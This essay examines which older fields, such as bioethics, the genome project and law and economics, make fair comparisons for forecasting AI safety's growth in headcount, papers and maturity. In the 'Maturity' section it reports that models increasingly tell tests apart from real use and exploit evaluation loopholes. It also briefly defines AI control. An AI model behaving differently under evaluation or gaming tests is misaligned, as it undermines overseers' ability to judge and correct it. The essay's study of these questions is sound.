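# Which past fields are a fair comparison for the growth of AI safety?

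## What is compared when AI safety is set beside older fields?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Technical researchers study how models compute their answers (interpretability), train models to behave as intended (alignment training) and test them for dangerous abilities. People in non-technical roles advise governments, draft policy, campaign and forecast how AI will develop. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses "AI safety" to mean any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

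*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the short history of AI safety into three periods. Until about 2000, a few mathematicians and futurists speculated about machines that might outsmart people. Then Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and a small circle began to reason about such machines with decision theory. The third period began soon after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of neural networks brought money, researchers and experiments on real systems to the field. AI safety work now takes place in AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in nonprofits and university groups, and in state bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

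AI safety has little history from which to predict how large the field will be in ten years, or when its methods will deserve trust, so people look at how fast older fields grew. "Grew" can mean that more people work in a field (headcount), that they publish more (output), or that the field has reached shared methods and results that outsiders rely on (maturity). These don't always happen together. For example, a field's headcount can rise quickly for a decade while the field still has no test that a regulator would accept.

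### Headcount

The usual source for the number of people working on AI safety is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working week on AI safety count as one. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, then used team pages, LinkedIn and published work to make what he calls an intuitive guess at the staff of each. He estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for 2025. His earlier estimate, for 2022, was 300 and 100.

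The 2025 list is longer than the old one and includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that the earlier estimate missed, so the doubling on the technical side and the fivefold rise on the other may overstate the growth. The middle column below adds up the staff of every organisation on the 2025 list that McAleese dates to 2022 or before.

| | 2022, first estimate | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 |
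|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 |

On a single consistent list, the non-technical side grew by about two thirds in three years, and the technical side by a little over half. This understates growth because the list gives only each organisation's current staff number, so a group that tripled its staff after 2022 looks just as big in 2022 as in 2025. True growth probably lies between this estimate and the earlier, higher one. For technical staff, the earlier estimate implies 26% a year and this one 16%, while McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%.

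The same problem is worse for earlier years. 80,000 Hours reports growth of 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen people to over a thousand, but it compares one person's count for 2017 with McAleese's for 2025. The organisations on McAleese's list that existed by 2017 add up to about 200 FTEs, which would make the growth roughly fivefold. That 200 is surely too high. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while McAleese's model gives about 50, and McAleese agreed that the model overstated the early years.

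Critics of the count object, more basically, that it covers only people at organisations that carry the AI safety label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group at Berkeley, pointed out that many academics work largely or wholly on safety without using the name, and that the list leaves out many Chinese groups. The count also includes some staff of labelled organisations who do other work, but the researcher expected this overcount to be smaller than the undercount. McAleese had already guessed, in a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations and that the true number could be much higher.

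Most spot checks suggest that the list undercounts. It gives the Berkeley group 10 FTEs, while the group's own researcher counted about 18. It gives the UK AI Security Institute 50 technical FTEs, while the institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff, though some of the difference may be recent hiring. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went up, and inferred that the true current figure is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, nearly 1,000 former students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, hold full-time AI safety jobs. That would be almost the whole field by the list's count, so the two sources probably define an AI safety job differently.

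Nobody appears to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. The closest substitute is an estimate of newcomers in training, which 80,000 Hours takes from two organisations that train them. The estimate for 2026 is about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others, or about twice the entire 2025 headcount. Fellowships are short, and not every fellow finds or wants a job in the field, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many people will work in it afterwards.

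### Output

Papers are easier to count than people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that the three big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four categories: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

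| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Two conferences have already accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did in 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers is a better measure of growth than the count, because the conferences more than quadrupled in size between 2019 and 2025. That share still rose about 18-fold over those years, and by 2026 it was about 25 times its 2019 level.

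It is harder to say how much of this is new work. The count excludes preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where safety researchers have long published. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, is an active topic in the field but has only 9 papers in the whole dataset. If researchers who once wrote blog posts now submit to conferences, that change of venue appears as growth in the table. The classification also does not score papers on their relevance to catastrophic risk. The team considered adding such a score but found that language models were poor judges of it.

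Even so, safety papers at these conferences rose more than fifteenfold from 2022 to 2025, while staff at dedicated organisations at most tripled. Researchers outside those organisations wrote most of the papers, so the two counts cover partly different groups of people.

A wider definition of AI safety gives a much higher count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, while the conference classification finds 215 for 2019 to 2023. Part of the gap comes from the size of the database and part from the definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few bad side effects.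 That would seem to cover a paper on keeping a crop-disease classifier accurate in poor light, which few people worried about catastrophe would count as safety research.

The growth rates differ as well. ETO found a rise of 312% in five years, or about fourfold, while the narrower conference count rose elevenfold in four years. The shares are close, though, at about 2% of all AI research in ETO's count and 1.5% of 2023 conference papers in the narrower one. AI safety looks small when measured by either share and large when measured by the 45,000 figure.

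It is also unclear where AI safety ends and AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias and fairness, begins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. That is a decent reason to treat them as separate fields when counting papers. McAleese's headcount separates them less strictly, since its non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work largely on the present social effects of AI.

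### Maturity

Maturity has no numerical measure, and the evidence on whether AI safety is mature is mixed. Burden et al. describe the field as maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous academic discipline. In the same chapter, they say the alignment problem, roughly how to make an AI system act on the values of the people it serves, is still unsolved. A field can become rigorous while such a problem remains open, but maturity, as used here, also requires that people outside the field can rely on its results.

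*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest survey of that question. The report is a point in the field's favour because governments asked for it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. In 2025, 12 AI companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve. Most such practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that global risk management frameworks are "still immature".

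Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before a model's release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Safety papers multiplied over the same period. So changes in the models set the field back on at least one measure of maturity, even as its output grew. A forecast of maturity based on the number of papers or people would miss this setback.

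### Reference classes and structural features

A kitchen renovation can illustrate the terms used in forecasting from older fields. Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. They can go through the builder's plan step by step, or ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Asking the neighbours is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases instead of the details of this one. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class. If seven out of ten ran a month late, the base rate for such delays is 70%.

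Now the couple learn that their house is a protected building and that the council must approve every change to a wall. Few of the neighbours needed such approval. The permit is a structural feature, meaning a lasting property of how the job is organised. Unlike the colour of the tiles, it gives the couple a reason to look only at kitchens in protected buildings, which may have taken twice as long.

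Five structural features might matter when comparing AI safety with older fields. The first is whether people set out to build the field, with fellowships, centres and grants, or it grew out of existing science without a plan. The second is who paid, since a single donor, a government and an industry each want different things and can each stop paying. The third is whether researchers agreed early on what the problems were and how to attack them, or argued about it for decades. The fourth is whether researchers could study their object freely or needed permission from the companies that owned it, as outside researchers often do with the most capable AI models. The fifth is how quickly the field learns from tests, since some fields can run an experiment in days and others learn only after each disaster.

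The choice of comparison changes how large AI safety looks, as a comment on McAleese's analysis shows. Using rough figures from ChatGPT with web search, the commenter gave the extremes of about 400,000 FTEs for the Apollo programme and one person, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. AI safety has very few people compared with Apollo, but it has had more than one since 2000. The commenter then turned to cases that seemed closer, including the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers between 1990 and 2003, and ITER, the international fusion reactor, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists since 2006. They concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

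Genome sequencing and fusion suggest different timelines for AI safety, though. The genome project finished in thirteen years, while ITER is in its twentieth year and its engineers are still assembling the reactor. Both are technical efforts of similar size aimed at one goal, so a forecaster who matches on those traits could pick either. The first would suggest that AI safety will succeed within about a decade, and the second that it will spend two decades without a working result. Genome researchers could learn faster because they could read a stretch of DNA, check it and improve their method many times a year, whereas ITER's engineers cannot test the whole machine until they have built it. Unlike AI safety, each was also set up as a single project with a budget and a definition of being finished.

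## What makes a shared feature relevant?

The Human Genome Project and ITER both resemble AI safety in size and in having a hard technical goal, but they suggest very different timelines. This is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. The logician John Venn discussed the problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later gave the best-known advice on it.

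Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a precise version, which they adapt from the philosopher Alan Hájek's treatment of 2007. Suppose a case belongs to two classes, A and B, and neither class lies wholly inside the other. A forecaster wants the probability that the case has some property F. The forecaster can measure how common F is in A and in B, which have many members, but not in the single case. The problem arises when

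Pr(F | A) ≠ Pr(F | B)

where Pr(F | A) means the probability of F among members of A.

One of their examples, borrowed from the legal literature, is a rodeo with 1,000 people in the stands, of whom only 10 paid. Ten are Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if the forecaster treats him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

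Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out the 99% figure, because scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than the crowd. It doesn't settle which of the other two figures to use, and the narrowest class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred. Most philosophers who follow Reichenbach hold that no conclusion is possible in that position. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a forecaster can often reach an informative conclusion without any figures for the overlap between the classes.

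This happens to work in the rodeo case, where nine scouts and two Canadians paid but only ten people paid in total. One of the payers must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred, so he paid. Numbers from the history of science rarely fit together this neatly.

Roth and Tolbert also show that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. If two statistical models disagree about a large share of a hospital's patients, the hospital can see what happens to those patients and correct the model that did worse. AI safety is a single case, so someone forecasting its growth can't do the same.

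### Features that change the rate

Reichenbach's rule leaves open which features to narrow by. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, answered that narrowing is worthwhile only if it changes the rate. In his terms, a feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome F within a class A if

Pr(F | A and C) ≠ Pr(F | A)

Salmon called a class homogeneous when no further relevant feature divides it. He advised using the broadest homogeneous class, since dividing it further only makes the sample smaller. In the kitchen example, 70% of the kitchens ran a month late. If 70% of the kitchens with green tiles also ran late, tile colour is irrelevant, and a couple who look only at green kitchens discard evidence without gaining anything. If 95% of the kitchens in protected buildings ran late, the building permit is relevant.

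This works well with thousands of kitchens but badly with twenty fields. Suppose ten of the twenty grew fast and ten grew slowly, and ten of them share a feature unrelated to growth. About 18% of the time, chance alone will divide the fast growers at least as unevenly as seven with the feature and three without, or the reverse. Someone who checks five such features, each independent of the others, has a 63% chance of finding at least one split this uneven. So a difference in growth rates isn't enough by itself, and there should also be a reason to expect it.

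### Why counting similarities fails

One or two older fields are too few to give a rate, so people who compare AI safety with them are arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of this argument. A source (here the older field) resembles a target (AI safety) in certain known ways, and the source has some further property, such as a decade of fast growth. The conclusion is that the target probably has that property too.

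John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, which suggests judging an analogy by counting resemblances and subtracting differences. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example that makes this method look wrong. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of line segments. For instance, if one thing matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from these shared rules that lines of the same length do too.

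Extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and in that respect it is more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though its climate was less like Antarctica's.

In an influential 1966 account of analogy in science, Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the connections between features within each case. Earth and Mars both have moons, but that similarity is no reason to think Mars can support life unless having a moon helps a planet support life. So Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected, in the case being argued from, to the property inferred in the other case. She also required that the other case not lack anything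 essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The encyclopedia argues that requiring a known cause is too strict, and gives Benjamin Franklin as a counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the electricity made in a laboratory, including its crooked path, its crack and its sulphurous smell. Laboratory electricity was also drawn to pointed metal, and Franklin guessed that lightning would be too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, but they occurred together in laboratory electricity, which made the guess reasonable. However, Franklin could test his guess, while nobody can test a forecast of the next ten years of AI safety in advance. With so few fields to look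 at, and so many accidental patterns among them, it seems safer to require a mechanism as well as a pattern.

Paul Bartha's more recent account keeps what is useful in Hesse but drops the insistence on causes. Bartha requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the projected one, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. In one of his examples, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To find out which differences between rectangles and boxes matter, Bartha would list everything the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether each item has a counterpart in three dimensions.

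For a field of research, an explanation of why the field grew takes the place of the proof. For example, the genome project and ITER were of similar size but moved at very different speeds, so size can't be what mainly set their pace. Size is therefore a poor reason to expect AI safety to move at the speed of either.

Some philosophers doubt that any such scheme can be made exact. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* argues that Bartha's criteria still rely on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical", and that he gives no formal way to combine them. John Norton goes further, arguing that there is no general logic of analogy, only particular facts that support particular comparisons. If Norton is right, a universal score for comparing fields would be a mistake, but we could still ask the same questions about each feature and answer them from the history.

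### Four tests for a structural feature

Four questions of this kind follow from the arguments above:

1. Is there a mechanism by which the feature would speed up or slow down growth?
2. Did past fields with the feature grow at a different rate from fields without it?
3. Could someone have judged whether a field had the feature before knowing how the field turned out?
4. Is it clear whether AI safety has the feature?

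A feature that fails any of these tests should not define the reference class. The mechanism test comes from Hesse and Bartha. It is easy to pass dishonestly, because people can think of a mechanism for almost anything. Public fear of a technology might speed up research on its dangers by bringing in money, or slow it down by driving capable people away. So anyone who proposes a mechanism has to say whether it speeds growth up or slows it down, and give some evidence that it operated in a real field. They also have to say which kind of growth it affects, since something that brings people into a field may not bring the field closer to results that outsiders rely on.

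It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism behind an analogy even when nobody can model the outcome directly, because knowing one mechanism takes much less than a full model. A doctor can know that smoking shortens lives without being able to work out when a given patient will die, and will still want to see the death rates of smokers. Asking for a mechanism is therefore compatible with the advice of Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), who in *Deciding How to Decide* recommend analogies to executives for just those decisions where nobody has a full causal model.

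The evidence test applies Salmon's condition to fields. It requires a sample that includes fields with and without the feature, including slow and failed ones. Sampling only fields that lasted or succeeded is survivorship bias, which can make a feature look like a cause of growth when the failed fields had it too.

The third question guards against hindsight. Historians often attribute a field's success to an inspiring founder or a problem that was ripe for solution, but they tend to identify these factors after the field has succeeded. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post by a superforecaster (someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments), describes the same difficulty in forecasting the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It identifies the reference classes that would have worked best for a forecast in March 2020, including one based on an epidemiological model of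 how the disease spreads, but points out that this hindsight doesn't help anyone who has to choose a class beforehand.

The last question is hard to answer for age. Young fields can grow quickly because they start from almost nothing, but AI safety's age depends on which starting point the forecaster chooses. It is 26 years old if it began with the Singularity Institute in 2000, and about 12 if it began with the funding and experiments that followed *Superintelligence*. A forecaster who compares it with other fields at the same age could therefore be looking at their second decade or their third.

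### The cost of narrowing

The more features a comparison uses, the harder it is to find a past field that matches on all of them, even if every feature is relevant. Five yes-or-no features make 32 possible combinations. If historians have documented 20 fields well, at least 12 of those combinations have no well-documented example.

In practice more than 12 combinations would be empty, because some fields would share a combination. The table below treats each feature as a coin toss, so every combination is equally likely. It gives the chance that none of the 20 fields has AI safety's combination, and the chance that at least two do.

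| Yes-or-no features | Combinations | Average fields in each | Chance of no match for AI safety | Chance of two or more matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 7% | 73% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 28% | 36% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.6 | 53% | 13% |

With five features, a forecaster would more likely than not find no matching field, and would have only a 13% chance of finding two. A single match gives a base rate of either 0% or 100%, which only describes what happened in that one field. These odds assume that features are independent, but some tend to occur together in real fields. A match is therefore easier to find if AI safety has a common combination of features, and harder if it has a rare one.

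Forecasters of building projects can be choosier because they have more past cases to draw on. *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management*, from strategy+business, describes a check on the passenger forecast for a proposed railway, the A-Train. The check started with 475 transport projects, of which 62 were comparable rail projects. Planners had badly overestimated demand in 53 of those 62. Selecting the same proportion from 20 fields would leave two or three.

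One solution is to compare fields on only two or three features. Another is to weight each field by its similarity to AI safety, so that imperfect matches still contribute. Dan Lovallo and his colleagues have tested the second approach.

### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) report two studies in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. The first was on private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit. A reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies familiar to the investor. The second compared ways to forecast film revenue. Similarity-based forecasting did better than regression models, which predict revenue from measured variables.

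Courtney and colleagues explain how the film method worked. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 wide-release films, covering the plot, the stars and other prominent features, and rated how similar it was to films already released. The forecast for the new film was the average revenue of the old ones, weighted by similarity:

forecast = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

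Here s is an old film's similarity rating and r is what it earned. If one old film with a rating of 8 earned $100 million and another with a rating of 2 earned $20 million, the forecast is $84 million. On average these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

Lovallo gives more impressive figures in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. He reports an average error of 25% for a version of the method that added similarity ratings to the usual regression variables, against 100% for a studio head's own forecasts. But the studio head's figure was off the cuff, and his examples (a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million) are off by 50%. It is therefore safer to claim only that the method was twice as accurate.

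The film study used overall similarity and worked, but the raters compared only films that had already been selected for relevant features, so the result doesn't contradict the philosophers. Lovallo says that the team first picked about 40 films for each comparison by genre, actors and story line, and he advises choosing a reference class by the variables that would matter most in a regression. Films also suit this method because there are hundreds of them, their revenue is all measured in dollars, and the result is known within months.

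The evidence from private equity is harder to interpret. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a group of investors forecast the return on one of their current investments step by step. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that their figure was more than double the return on the closest ones. The two methods can therefore give very different answers, but the investment was still running, so the exercise doesn't show which was right.

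Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested analogies on eight real conflicts, which are closer to the history of institutions. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Experts read a disguised description of each conflict with three to six possible outcomes. Some picked the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. For each of these experts, the researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

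| How the forecast was made | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The evidence is thin because eight conflicts are a small sample and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. When people tried to think of analogies and couldn't, Green and Armstrong also counted their forecasts, 44 in all, as made without a method. Experts who could name several analogies may have known more about the subject, although those with more years of experience in managing conflicts were no more accurate.

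In the same study, using more analogies did not always improve accuracy. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies by four different rules, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%, below the 46% from each expert's single closest analogy. Perhaps a longer search helps mainly because it turns up a better match. Lovallo and colleagues, by contrast, got their good results from averaging over a class of cases. Both studies are evidence against stopping at the first analogy that comes to mind, but neither shows how much weight the more distant cases deserve.

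The cases also have to be real. In a companion study, which Green and Armstrong (2017) posted online, novices imagined 100 situations similar to each conflict and estimated how often each decision would occur. Their 89 forecasts were no more accurate than a comparison set of 96 forecasts.

Without prompting, people look for very few comparisons. The studio head told Lovallo that he sometimes used one earlier film as a guide, but never more than two. Green and Armstrong recount how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales. Two critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

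Irrelevant cues can also influence the choice. Another McKinsey Quarterly article describes an experiment in which Stanford students played a State Department official responding to an invented act of aggression. Students who heard details reminiscent of the years before World War II were more likely to choose force, while those who heard details reminiscent of Vietnam tended to stay out. Neither war had any real similarity to the situation, and none of the students noticed the influence.

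### Kahneman's textbook, and several classes at once

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a well-known story about reference classes. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, though his own guess a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

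The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the method. That is fair, since it is one case and Fox was working from memory. The story is more useful as an example of a well-chosen class. Kahneman asked how other teams building a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same point in the work. Such teams face similar delays (he mentions illnesses, divorces and trouble with bureaucracies), which gives a reason to expect similar outcomes. Fox could also place the team in the class without knowing how the project would end. He also remembered the teams that gave up. If he had thought only of finished textbooks, he would have forecast seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance of no book at all.

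The class is seldom this obvious. In a 2023 interview quoted by the Conversable Economist blog, Kahneman considers a director's next film, which belongs both with the director's earlier films and with other films of the genre. He thinks Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford expert on large projects, would advise picking more than one class and looking at the statistics of each. If the statistics are roughly similar, the forecast is probably about right, and if they aren't, the forecaster needs to think more.

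*Multitudinous outside views* gives similar advice and shows how awkward it can be to follow, using the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. The life expectancy of North Korean men is 68. His brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. These two reference classes agree fairly well if one leaves out the brother, but neither is much help in estimating the risk of a coup. The most relevant class seems to be dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Qaddafi killed after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

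Agreement between classes is therefore worth most when they have few members in common and aren't biased in the same way. Two lists of past fields that both include the genome project will tend to agree for that reason alone, and lists drawn up from memory will mostly contain fields that succeeded. In the podcast, Lovallo advises everyone involved to settle on the reference cases before seeing the answer, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. This would also help in disputes where each side picks its own class.

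Disagreement between comparisons can also be useful, because it gives the forecaster a specific difference to explain. Genome researchers could test their methods far more often than ITER's engineers can, so the speed of learning is a candidate for the four tests. But one pair of projects isn't enough to show that it explains the gap between them.

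## Does it matter whether a field was built on purpose, and who paid?

Whether a field was built on purpose is a separate question from who paid for it, so a past field may match AI safety on one and not the other. A foundation can create a field that would not otherwise exist, or fund one that was going to grow anyway. People can also set out to build a field and find almost nobody willing to pay for it.

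Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) looked at whether eight fields and movements were built on purpose and who paid for them. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. It had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas and wanted to know what had worked in other fields.

Muehlhauser looked for cases in Open Philanthropy's earlier research, an almanac of American philanthropy, his colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose among them mostly by how closely they resembled AI safety as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good histories existed. He read or skimmed more than 50 books. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly, and he warns that his impressions of those are more likely to be wrong.

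His main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. They include workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres for an academic field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for a movement. He also found that fields differ hugely in who pays, how actively the funders set the strategy, and how much of the growth has internal causes. Internal causes are things the field's own people do, such as running a fellowship, while external causes are changes in the world around them, such as a war or a recession.

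But nobody knows how many attempts left no history behind, so "often work" is not a base rate. Muehlhauser started partly from a spreadsheet of cases that Open Philanthropy had linked from a post called "Philanthropy's Success Stories". The histories that Open Philanthropy commissioned from other people, listed in its *History of Philanthropy*, also lean toward successes. They cover the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the successful fight for marriage equality, the fall in the price of HIV drugs and the founding of two think tanks.

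Suppose funders tried to build 40 fields, 30 faded before anyone wrote about them, and seven of the other ten grew. Someone who read all the histories would put the success rate at 70%, but the true rate would be 17.5%. Muehlhauser did include two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but both had attracted several books. A field that a foundation started and dropped after five years probably would not attract that many.

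Choosing cases for their similarity to AI safety skews the comparison less, because it doesn't favor fields that succeeded. But these cases were chosen for their similarity to AI safety in 2016, when the field was far smaller.

### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and other new treatments then raised new ethical questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most of the medical profession did not want to spend its time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers did, and some of them began to work on medical ethics full time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, these people were ready.

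Foundations paid for much of this. The Rockefeller Foundation gave early money to the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which also received federal grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Early recruits there wrote two of the field's most influential texts, the Belmont Report and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

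In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. So bioethics became more mature as well as larger, since courts and medical schools came to rely on its work. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how large the effect was.

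Part of the luck of American bioethics was a gap in authority over medical ethics that no funder had created. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attributes the gap to the American Medical Association, which left ethical judgments to each doctor's conscience from 1903 until the 1970s. European medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there stayed in a secondary role even though Europe faced the same new technologies.

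This is the closest thing in the study to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that an external cause mattered a great deal. It can't rule out that the money mattered too, because American bioethicists had both the gap and foundation funding. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says it is hard to know.

Government endorsement could also work quickly. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in only 4.3% of larger American hospitals. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up, and by 1985 about 60% had one. The two figures may cover different kinds of hospital, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

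### Fields with a few rich backers

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, already had its own journals, textbooks and societies in the United States by the early 1980s, but it was still small for a country with so many people approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up almost all its other work to enlarge the field. It paid for research centres, doctoral students and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject.

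By 2012 the Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants in geriatrics, worth $451 million. Some had disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them. The amount spent is evidently a poor guide to the effect, since geriatrics cost several times as much as bioethics, even after adjusting for inflation, and he describes only bioethics as a revolution.

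Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, needed much less. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from the Volker Fund, a conservative foundation. Henry Manne, its leading organiser, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Manne also ran a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts.

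In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had one, other schools felt they had to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989. The field also offered many easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

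The same political movement is a useful test of whether it matters who pays. In the 1970s, conservatives set up public-interest law firms, which bring court cases to advance a cause. The early firms depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their own companies. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz criticised this dependence, among other faults. Many conservative foundations moved their money, and a second generation of firms did far better at bringing important cases before the Supreme Court.

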